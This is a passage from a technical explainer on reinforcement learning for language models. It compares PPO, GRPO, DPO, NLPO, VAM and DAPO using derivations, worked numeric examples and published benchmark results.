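Removing the value network saves a lot of memory, because the program holds three models instead of four and trains only one. It also removes a source of error, since an inaccurate value network assigns the wrong credit to tokens. But the policy must generate several answers to every prompt, which is slow. The method also gives every token in an answer the same credit, so "very" again gets part of the penalty for "very bad".

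### PPO and GRPO compared

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared the two methods on GLM4-9B, an open model from Zhipu AI. They trained it with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters and with 4 or 16 answers per prompt. The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The supervised model scored 50.7.

| Answers per prompt | Reward model | PPO | GRPO |
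|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9B | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 16 | 9B | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 16 | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The methods differed by at most 0.3 points, while using the larger reward model raised the score by up to 1.6. But GRPO policies drifted much further from the supervised model, and their answers grew longer. PPO's reward also rose more steadily.

This comparison isolates the effect of the value network unusually well because Hou and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt and normalised the rewards within each prompt for both PPO and GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore cannot explain why GRPO drifted further.

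Another difference might explain the drift. Hou and colleagues found training without a value network less stable, so they multiplied GRPO's negative rewards by a constant below 1. With a made-up constant of 0.5, the four advantages in the example become 1.51, 0.30, −0.45 and −0.45, which average +0.23 instead of zero. The policy then tends to assign more probability to whatever it writes, much as Choshen and colleagues' translation system did with a constant reward. Hou and colleagues did not test whether this caused the drift.

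Their comparison also doesn't show which policy people would prefer, because all five tests in the table have right answers, and people may like or dislike a longer answer that reaches the same result. The PPO experiments did include a test of general preferences, AlignBench, but the results were less encouraging. Raising the number of answers per prompt to 16 noticeably lowered the score. Hou and colleagues suggest using four or eight.

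### When every answer gets the same reward

If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, because the policy may fail a hard problem every time.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, show how much reinforcement learning depends on the first few successes. They vary the starting model, the reward and the prompts, but do not compare algorithms. In their simplest experiment, a model earns a reward only for producing one particular film quotation about a box of chocolates.

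Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.52% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 attempts, before or after training. At their starting rates, Qwen2-7B had a 25% chance of at least one success in a group of eight answers, while Qwen3-1.7B had a 4% chance.

Partial credit helps because it distinguishes better failed attempts from worse ones. When Clay and colleagues rewarded closeness to the quotation, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to correct the model's answer, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%. On one math competition problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to 10.2% with a reward only for the right answer, and reached 92.2% when a judge model also gave credit for five intermediate steps.

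In Clay and colleagues' experiments, the models that benefited from a more detailed reward already succeeded between about 0.3% and 4% of the time. Qwen3-8B stayed at zero even with partial credit, and so did every model that had first been trained to avoid the target. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour with almost no probability in the original model.

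A preference reward model gives partial credit and rarely assigns two different answers exactly the same score, so few groups in preference training provide no learning signal. The danger is that GRPO will train the model on meaningless differences in score.

In another experiment, they sampled eight answers per prompt and gave each a random reward between 0 and 1, so the differences between rewards were meaningless. When they trained the supervised version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on only 100 mathematics prompts, its score on a test of school mathematics (GSM8K) fell from 86% to about 32%, but its general knowledge barely declined. With 10,000 varied prompts, its scores on all three tests they tracked collapsed after about 400 steps.

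Yet a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards on a narrow set of problems. Clay and colleagues think this model already favoured correct reasoning, so making it more confident was enough. If they are right, comparing training algorithms on such a model may mostly measure how quickly each one strengthens tendencies the model already had. A run with random rewards would be an easy control for this effect.

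### Deriving the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and others published in 2023, removes both the reward model and the sampling. Liu and colleagues classify it as a one-stage method, unlike the usual two-stage method of fitting a reward and then optimising it.

The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under the drift penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

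$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So any policy can be read as the best policy for some reward, and this formula recovers the reward. The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the difference into the loss for reward models gives a loss for the policy itself:

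$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)]\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where y<sub>c</sub> and y<sub>r</sub> are again the chosen and rejected answers. Everything in it is a smooth function of the policy's probabilities, so ordinary gradient descent works.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference between the logarithms becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.139), or 53%, and the loss falls only to 0.63.

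When β is small, the policy therefore has to change a lot. An 82% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.5. To predict it with β = 0.1, the difference between the logarithms must reach 15, which means the relative odds of the two answers must change by a factor of about 3.3 million.

For each pair, the gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, as supervised fine-tuning would, and lowers that of the rejected one. The update scales both terms by β times the probability that the policy currently assigns to the rejected answer being preferred.

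### What DPO gives up

DPO trains the policy on answers collected beforehand, often from a different model, so the training includes no feedback on what the policy would write now. PPO and the group methods keep sampling from the policy, so if it develops a recurring fault, the reward model may give the faulty answers lower scores.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, construct a small example of the problem. There are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. The data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If the policy gives those answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

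$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right).$$

This loss is at its minimum whenever b is zero, whatever the value of a. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though nobody expressed a preference about the third answer. PPO could not learn this policy, because its drift penalty would be infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

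The example is extreme, since a softmax never produces an exact zero. But the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each pair have changed relative to each other. It can decrease while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor, and the lost probability can go to texts that are not in the data.

DPO also leaves the developer without a separate reward model, which could be used to score new answers, pick the best of several, or train on prompts for which nobody has compared any answers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to train a model with 13 billion parameters, using PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set. The smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. The benefit was limited to this narrow goal, since adding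 mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not improve the overall average.

Iterative DPO recovers some of what standard DPO loses. In each round, the current policy generates new answers, a reward model labels which are better, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The new policy then becomes the reference model for the next round. Iterative DPO is closer to PPO than standard DPO is, because it uses fresh samples and a reward model, but it still avoids the value network.

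### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. The dialogue and safety results below come from Llama 2 7B, and the programming results from Code Llama 34B. Models not used in training scored dialogue, safety and helpfulness.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
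| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the safety data | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

GPT-4 also compared the dialogue answers directly. It preferred PPO to DPO in 42% of cases and DPO to PPO in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO led iterative DPO by 36% to 28%.

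The safety experiment shows that DPO depends heavily on its data. Starting from a model trained on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, while PPO reached 99.5% from the same start. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the preference data raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. But that last step removed much of the data the model could learn helpfulness from, and its helpfulness score dropped from +2.46 to −2.86.

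DPO did very badly on the programming tasks, but those results are a poor guide to preference training. PPO had an almost perfect reward because code can be checked automatically by running it. On CodeContest, the DPO pairs consisted of correct and incorrect solutions from the dataset instead of the model's own attempts, and the trained model wrote meaningless fragments. It scored zero, while the starting model solved 15% of the problems, which suggests that the run collapsed.

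Xu and colleagues also tuned PPO carefully. Their first version, with a batch size of 64, solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far below the supervised model. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same three changes together raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718.

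This result conflicts with that of Ahmadian and colleagues, although both teams trained a Llama model with about 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data. In one study, DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers was 30 points higher than PPO's, while in the other, GPT-4 preferred PPO. Such large differences between two attempts at the same method make it hard to trust any ranking based on one team's PPO.

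Ivison and colleagues ran a more even test. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a supervised model based on Llama 2, and trained it with both PPO and DPO on each of five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs per dataset. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The table gives each model's average score over six kinds of skill, measured with 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

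| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO's overall score was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, and Ivison and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05). PPO was better at coding on every dataset, by an average of 2.9 points. It was worse at truthfulness by an average of 2.5 points, with DPO ahead on four of the five datasets.

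PPO's reported lead of 2.3 points over DPO on safety is misleading because it comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. On that data, both methods made the model less safe, but PPO's safety score ended 12.1 points above DPO's. On the other four datasets combined, PPO was very slightly behind. PPO may be less sensitive to bad data, but one dataset isn't enough to establish that.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. A larger reward model raised PPO's best average slightly, from 62.2 to 62.8. With Llama 3 8B as the base, DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with the 70-billion-parameter reward model.

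In Malik and colleagues' later experiments with Tulu 3 8B, the best PPO run also beat DPO, by less than half a point. Overall, well-run PPO beats DPO by roughly half a point to two points on broad tests. Whether that gain is worth the extra work depends on the project. PPO needs a reward model, a value network and a great deal of text generation, while DPO needs only the preference pairs and two copies of the policy.

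### What developers use

Xu and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, used PPO, while models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks. Developers had used DPO for many open models by then, including Mistral AI's Mixtral-Instruct. Meta had used PPO for Llama 2, but Hou and colleagues note that its report on Llama 3 describes only DPO. OpenAI had not disclosed the method behind o1, its first model trained to reason at length.

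Developers can also use different methods for different rewards. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 3 (2025) with supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO on preference pairs. For reinforcement learning, it prepared prompts in mathematics, coding and instruction following whose answers a program can check. Ivison and colleagues, largely from the same institute, had recommended PPO for preferences a year earlier, but its advantage of about one point over DPO was presumably not enough to justify the extra computation.

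This division of labour makes sense because preference pairs are expensive to collect but easy to reuse, and DPO gets most of the available improvement out of them. When answers are checkable, a checker can give every new attempt an accurate reward with almost no effort. A method that can't learn from new attempts wastes this main advantage.

The DPO stage may also affect the reinforcement learning that follows. When Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models with random rewards, the base model's output became disordered first, then the supervised model's, and then the DPO model's. They attribute this order to each stage making the model more certain of its answers. That certainty protects against a bad reward but also leaves the policy with fewer alternatives to try.

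## Restricting which tokens the model may choose: NLPO and related methods

NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization) lets the policy choose only among the likelier tokens at each step of a rollout. This deliberately limits exploration, which also shrinks when a policy becomes very certain of its answers. Ramamurthy and colleagues examined the method most closely on film reviews, where the evidence that it beats PPO is weak. Those experiments also hardly test the hypothesis behind NLPO, that large vocabularies make training unstable.

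### From illegal moves to unlikely words

Masking comes from games, where the rules make many actions impossible. A text adventure, for example, rejects most of the commands a player could type. An action mask marks which actions are available in the current state. The program sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Ramamurthy and colleagues name three works of this kind as their inspiration. Tom Zahavy and others (2018) trained a second network to predict which commands a text game would reject, and removed those commands from the options. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and Matthew Hausknecht (2020) used a graph to constrain which commands a policy could give in text games. Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón (2020) studied how policy-gradient methods behave when the mask is based on the rules of the game. Masking is now a standard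 option outside language. SB3-Contrib provides a ready-made implementation, *Maskable PPO*, with an example in which 60 of the 80 actions are invalid.

No such rules determine which word can come next in a sentence. For example, "seventeen" is unlikely after "The soup was", but "The soup was seventeen dollars" is a valid sentence. A mask for text therefore has to rely on a judgement about which words are plausible, and it will sometimes remove the right one.

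*Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021) took that judgement from a separate language model. Its method, TrufLL, trains a policy that starts with random weights. The policy is given an image and an answer, and writes a question that has that answer. A second, pre-trained model then answers the question from the image, and the policy receives a reward of 1 if the answers match.

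At each step, TrufLL allows only words that are plausible under the separate language model. Martin and colleagues tried four rules: the k most probable words, every word above a probability threshold, the top-p set, and the words drawn in k random samples from the model. The first rule always allows the same number of words, while the others allow more when the model spreads its probability over many words. This suits language because few words can follow "once upon a", while thousands can follow "I bought a".

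The table shows results on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated images of simple objects. The first column of figures is the share of questions that led to the intended answer. BLEU measures similarity to the dataset's questions, and self-BLEU measures similarity among ten questions about the same image and answer.

| Training | Intended answer | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on CLEVR questions | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
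| Supervised, then PPO | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| PPO from random weights | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| The same, with a penalty for drift from the outside language model | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| TrufLL, mask from the outside language model | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| TrufLL, mask from a model of CLEVR questions | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

A hard mask based on an outside language model worked, but a penalty based on the same model did not. In these runs, the mask allowed only words with a probability above 0.05, so the policy never had more than 19 to choose from. The mask also reduced variety, and the policy's self-BLEU of 0.95 means that it generated almost the same question ten times.

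PPO trained from random weights still failed on CLEVR, whose vocabulary has only 86 words, which is evidence against vocabulary size as the cause. A random policy almost never writes a grammatical question, whether it chooses from 86 words or 50,000, and the mask helped because it supplied the grammar.

Martin and colleagues describe their policy as learning "(almost) from scratch". The "almost" is needed because the policy relied on outside models. The one for CLEVR was trained on two related datasets with the same vocabulary. For a second task, with ordinary photographs and a vocabulary of 14,810 words, the mask came from GPT-2, which was first given 100 example questions from the dataset.

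### How NLPO works

NLPO starts from a pre-trained policy, which already knows its grammar, and takes the mask from an earlier copy of that same policy. It runs as follows:

1. The program makes a copy of the policy, called the masking policy.
2. At each step of a rollout, the copy computes its probabilities for the next token. The program finds the top-p set, which is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p.
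3. The program sets the policy's own probability to zero for every token outside that set, rescales the others, and samples.
4. The reward, the penalty for drift, the advantages and the clipped updates are the same as in PPO.
5. Every μ iterations, the program replaces the copy with the current policy.

The current policy samples the text, and the old copy only determines which tokens it may sample from. AllenAI's *Natural Language Policy Optimization*, a short project page about the method, makes this clear, but the paper's pseudocode can give the impression that the old copy generates the text.

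Suppose the copy gives six tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, and p is 0.9. The first three sum to only 0.87 and the first four sum to 0.93, so the mask keeps four tokens. Just after a refresh, the policy and the copy are identical, so dividing by 0.93 raises the policy's probability for the first token from 0.50 to 0.538.

After some updates, the policy differs from the unchanged copy. In the table's made-up example, the new policy gives token E a higher probability than before, perhaps because updates for other texts changed shared parameters.

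| Token | Copy | Current policy | Sampling under the old mask | Sampling after a refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.482 | 0.435 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.361 | 0.326 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.048 | 0 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.141 |
| F | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Under the old mask, the policy cannot choose E, however much it now favours it. The refresh adds E to the allowed tokens and removes D. The mask therefore limits how much the policy can change, as does the penalty for drift. Ramamurthy and colleagues argue that the mask reflects the task better than the penalty does, because it comes from a policy that has already learned something about the task, while the penalty refers to the original model. They also warn that if the starting policy has learned nothing about the task, the mask will remove the wrong tokens.

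Restricting tokens this way requires keeping one more copy of the language model in memory and running it for every token of every rollout. The extra memory and computation hardly matter for the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 used in the film-review experiments, but they would be substantial for a 70-billion-parameter policy.

### What the two extra settings do

NLPO adds two settings to PPO's: p, which controls how strict the mask is, and μ, which controls how long it goes between updates. Ramamurthy and colleagues varied each separately on the film-review task, holding the other at p = 0.9 or μ = 20 and keeping everything else as it was in the best PPO run.

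| Mask size p | Sentiment | | Refresh interval μ | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.579 ± 0.021 | | 1 | 0.594 ± 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.588 ± 0.019 | | 10 | 0.622 ± 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 ± 0.010 | | 20 | 0.637 ± 0.013 |
| 0.7 | 0.619 ± 0.013 | | 50 | 0.603 ± 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.637 ± 0.013 | | | |

Perplexity hardly changed, staying between 32.4 and 33.4 in every run.

Sentiment scores rose steadily as the mask loosened, the opposite of what one would expect if removing more tokens helps, as the hypothesis implies. Ramamurthy and colleagues answer that performance rises up to a point and then falls, since p = 1 removes the mask and turns NLPO back into PPO. But the only evidence for the fall is a single comparison, between 0.637 at p = 0.9 and about 0.605 for PPO.

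The pseudocode measures the refresh interval μ in iterations, each a round of rollouts and updates, and the film-review runs had 50 rounds. On that reading, the copy at μ = 50 remains the original GPT-2 throughout training, and the result of 0.603 is the same as PPO's with no mask. At μ = 1 the copy is always up to date, so NLPO reduces to PPO with ordinary top-p sampling, and the result is slightly worse than PPO's. Any benefit comes from the values in between, where the program refreshes the mask only a few times per run.

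It is unclear why a moderately old mask would work best. One possible reason is that when the mask comes from the current policy, a token that drops out of the top-p set stops appearing in rollouts, so its probability can recover only through changes to shared parameters. An older mask keeps such tokens available for longer. The difference between 0.594 and 0.637 is probably real on this task, given its size relative to the variation between runs. It is unknown whether 20 would be a good value for longer training or another task.

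### NLPO against PPO on film reviews

In the most direct test, both methods have the same target for drift. The figures after ± show the variation across five random seeds. The last two rows are for runs that start from a model with supervised fine-tuning on positive reviews.

| Drift target | PPO sentiment | NLPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | NLPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.546 ± 0.022 | 0.564 ± 0.043 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
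| 0.05 | 0.594 ± 0.022 | 0.582 ± 0.037 | 33.8 | 33.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 0.611 ± 0.023 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| No penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 0.858 ± 0.029 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| 0.1, after SFT | 0.626 ± 0.014 | 0.620 ± 0.014 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| No penalty, after SFT | 0.796 ± 0.004 | 0.777 ± 0.042 | 42.9 | 41.0 |

NLPO and PPO each have the higher sentiment in three of the six rows, and differences between random seeds could easily explain every gap. The abstract also claims that NLPO is more stable, but in this table its results varied more than PPO's in four of the six rows, and about twice as much at the three ordinary drift targets.

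NLPO looks better in the experiments on the discount factor and the labelling budget, where it scored 0.637 against PPO's 0.605, than in the main result, where it scored 0.611. The most likely reason is a different refresh interval, μ. The paper's list of settings for film reviews gives μ = 5, which fits the main result, since 0.611 falls between the scores for μ = 1 and μ = 10. The score of 0.637 is identical to the one for μ = 20.

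So a tuned NLPO probably beats PPO slightly here. The comparison still favors NLPO, because its figure is the best of eight combinations of p and μ, while PPO has neither setting. If all eight combinations were equally good, picking the highest score would add about 0.01 by chance, which is a third of the lead. Tuning PPO's learning rate or penalty with the same number of trial runs might have closed the rest of the gap.

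The best evidence for NLPO is that it produces more natural text than PPO when the reward is poor. With a classifier trained on only 10% of the labels, the two methods reached the same sentiment, but PPO's text had a perplexity of 35.9 and NLPO's 33.5. With half of the labels, the figures were 36.0 and 33.4, and with all of them the difference was less than one point. NLPO probably helps more with a weak classifier because such a classifier is more likely to overrate odd wording, and the mask stops the policy from producing much of it.

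Human raters gave NLPO and PPO similar scores. Without supervised training first, NLPO's continuations scored 0.03 higher than PPO's on a five-point scale for both coherence and positive sentiment, and neither difference was close to significant. After supervised training, the difference in sentiment was 0.09, with a reported p-value of 0.035.

That p-value deserves little trust. It comes from Tukey's test, which uses the same noise estimate for every pair of methods, and each method had about 300 ratings, so a larger gap should always have a smaller p-value. But in the same table, a sentiment gap of 0.06 has a p-value of 0.001, while a gap of 0.15 has a p-value of 0.591, so at least some of these figures must be wrong. On the automatic measure, PPO scored slightly higher than NLPO after supervised training, 0.626 to 0.620, although the paper's summary lists this as a win for NLPO.

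The paper reports that NLPO also outperformed PPO on the six tasks other than film reviews when both followed supervised training. Independent comparisons are hard to find, and the method has not been widely adopted. In 2026, Yang and colleagues name PPO and GRPO as the two methods that dominate current training.

### Sampling with a mask and updating without it

Masking makes it easy to miscalculate PPO's importance ratio, which depends on the probability a token had when it was sampled. Under the mask in the first example, token A was sampled with probability 0.538. The paper's pseudocode uses the unmasked policy in both the numerator and the denominator, so the denominator for token A is 0.50 instead. Forgetting to divide the logits by the sampling temperature is a similar mistake.

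The two versions differ by a simple factor. Let Z be the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed tokens. The masked probability of an allowed token is its ordinary probability divided by Z, so

$$\rho_{\text{masked}} = \rho_{\text{plain}} \times \frac{Z_{\text{old}}}{Z_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose an update lowers Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, from 0.93 to 0.80 while leaving those tokens in the same proportions. Token A's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so the plain ratio is 0.86, most of the way to PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8. Under the mask, the policy still chooses A 53.8% of the time, and the masked ratio is 1. Clipping based on the plain ratio therefore responds to a change that has not affected the rollouts.

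The direction of the update changes too. For an allowed token,

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) + \log Z(s).$$

Training on the plain probability therefore adjusts the choice among the allowed tokens, as it should, but it also raises Z whenever the advantage is positive and lowers Z whenever it is negative. Lowering Z moves probability onto forbidden tokens, which the policy cannot sample until the mask changes, so no reward can correct the shift.

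If the advantages at each step average zero, the pushes on Z cancel over many samples and only add noise; otherwise, the error is systematic. For example, a constant reward of 1 with no baseline had no effect on average in the soup example, but here the average push on a token's logit is its masked probability minus its plain one. This is 0.538 − 0.50 = +0.038 for token A and 0 − 0.04 = −0.04 for the forbidden token E. Even a reward that carries no information would therefore keep lowering the probability of forbidden tokens.

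The remedy is to store the mask with each token and apply it again in the update. SB3-Contrib's code for masked PPO applies the mask before computing the log-probability of the chosen action, so it records the masked log-probability. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes doing the same for ordinary top-p sampling, by keeping the masks from the rollout and applying them to the current policy during training.

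RL4LMs does at least keep the necessary information. Its rollout buffer for NLPO stores each step's mask along with the old log-probability and the advantage, so the code may be sounder than the pseudocode.

One of the ablations suggests otherwise. When the mask leaves only one token, that token's masked probability is 1 regardless of the parameters, so the step contributes nothing to a correct update. At p = 0.1 this happens whenever the copy gives its most likely token a probability of at least 10%, which is common in ordinary prose. Those runs still raised sentiment from 0.489 to 0.579. That gain seems easier to explain if the update ignored the mask, though the steps where the mask left more than one token may have been enough to produce it.

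### Is the vocabulary really too large?

Apart from its hundredth-of-a-point gain over PPO, a decent argument for masking is that it prevents the policy from drawing unlikely tokens that training might then reinforce. Suppose 7% of the probability at each step lies outside the top-p set, as in the first example. In a 48-token film-review continuation, the policy would draw 3.4 of these tokens on average, and 97% of continuations would contain at least one. A 500-token answer would contain 35 on average. Some would be fine, like "seventeen", but many would be mistakes. Because the whole text gets one score, training on a good continuation also makes any strange word in it more probable.

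But PPO probably never faced this problem in the film-review experiments. Ramamurthy and colleagues sampled from the 50 most probable tokens at each step and kept that setting for all methods "for fair comparison". If they followed their own advice to sample the same way in training as in testing, PPO was choosing among 50 tokens rather than 50,000, and NLPO among the more probable of those 50.

Testing the hypothesis would require a PPO run that samples from the full vocabulary, or a comparison of otherwise similar models with different vocabulary sizes. The paper includes neither, so a difference between NLPO and PPO shows at most that trimming an already short list of candidate tokens can help.

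The opposing view, which Ahmadian and colleagues used to argue for plain REINFORCE, is that a large vocabulary matters much less for a pre-trained policy than for a random one, because pre-training has already concentrated the probability on a few tokens. GPT-2's continuations of the reviews had a perplexity of about 32 before any reinforcement learning, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. In a policy-gradient update, the gradient on an unchosen token's logit is proportional to that token's probability, so the tens of thousands of tokens with almost no probability have almost no influence on the step. PPO's failure from random weights on CLEVR, with a vocabulary of only 86 words, also supports this view.

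For a trained policy, having too few options may be a bigger problem than having too many. When Choshen and colleagues' translation system did not rank the right word first, it often ranked it fourth or lower. A policy rarely tries such a word even without a mask, and it cannot try the word at all if the mask limits it to a top-p set that leaves the word out.

### Removing the likely choices instead

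In *VAM* (verbalized action masking), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mask the options that the policy keeps choosing, so that it has to try something else, whereas NLPO masks the options that the policy was unlikely to choose. They test VAM on chess, with an entire move as the action.

The mask is a list of allowed moves written into the prompt, and the program does not alter the policy's probabilities. If the policy outputs a move not on the list, or an answer the program can't parse, the policy receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. A larger penalty enforces the list more strictly. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy never chooses a move outside the list, which makes the method equivalent to an ordinary hard mask.

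The list is part of the prompt, so the policy samples freely from its own probabilities given that prompt. The update uses the same probabilities, which avoids the mismatch in the importance ratio.

For each position, the Stockfish chess engine scores every legal move. The policy then proposes a group of moves. If the group doesn't include the highest-scoring move, the program removes the proposed moves from the list of legal moves and prompts the policy again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Each round forms a separate group for GRPO.

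Suppose the policy plays one move 60% of the time, another 30%, and the best move 1%. A group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of including the best move. If the first group contains only the two most likely moves, the program removes both from the list. If the policy then chooses only from the list and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining moves, the best move's probability rises to 0.01/0.10 = 10%, and the next group has a 57% chance of including it.

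Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles. VAM solved more puzzles than GRPO at both sizes, and the smaller model trained with VAM beat the larger one trained with GRPO. Both methods used the same training positions and the same number of attempts, so the extra rounds did not simply add computation.

In full games, VAM also lost less per move on average than GRPO, according to Stockfish. This comparison is harder to interpret because VAM learned from positions in games played during training. Zhang and colleagues' tests show that using these positions instead of a fixed dataset improves full-game play but worsens puzzle results. If GRPO learned from the fixed dataset, some of VAM's advantage in this comparison comes from its training positions.

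VAM depends on a program that can list every legal chess move, usually a few dozen, and an engine, Stockfish, that can identify the best one. The engine's choice determines when VAM stops removing moves. Open-ended writing has no such list or engine, so applying VAM to it would require first generating candidate answers and replacing Stockfish with a reward model.

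## Limiting how far each token's probability may move

PPO's clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability, but in absolute terms the limit is much tighter for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. The importance ratio, which is the token's new probability divided by its old one, is usually limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token that rises from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2, far outside these limits, although its probability has moved by only 0.001. A token that falls from 0.95 to 0.77 has a ratio of 0.81, just inside them, although its probability has moved by 0.18, which is 180 times as much.

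The limits apply to each batch separately, so they slow the rise of a rare token's probability without preventing it. If a useful token's probability rose by 20% with every batch, it would take 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5. The upper limit has no effect on a token whose probability starts above 0.83, because 1.2 times that probability is more than 1.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a shortcut in PPO. Its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization, limited the divergence between the old and new distributions over all possible next tokens. One such measure is the total variation divergence, which is the amount of probability that has moved:

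$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(a) - 1|\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over all the tokens the old policy might draw, but PPO uses only the token that the policy drew. When "good" rises from 0.30 to 0.46 in the soup example, the divergence is 0.16. The estimate from a single draw is 0.27 if the policy wrote "good" and 0.11 if it wrote "bad". With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, many of them very rare, the estimate from a single draw can be much further off.

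### Raising the upper limit

The simplest remedy is to allow larger increases. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses separate limits for increases and decreases:

$$\ell_t = \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_t\big), \qquad \epsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\ \epsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28.$$

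The ByteDance team found that the policy's entropy fell quickly under GRPO, until the answers in some groups were nearly identical. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggested that clipping was keeping less likely tokens from becoming more probable. The team left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

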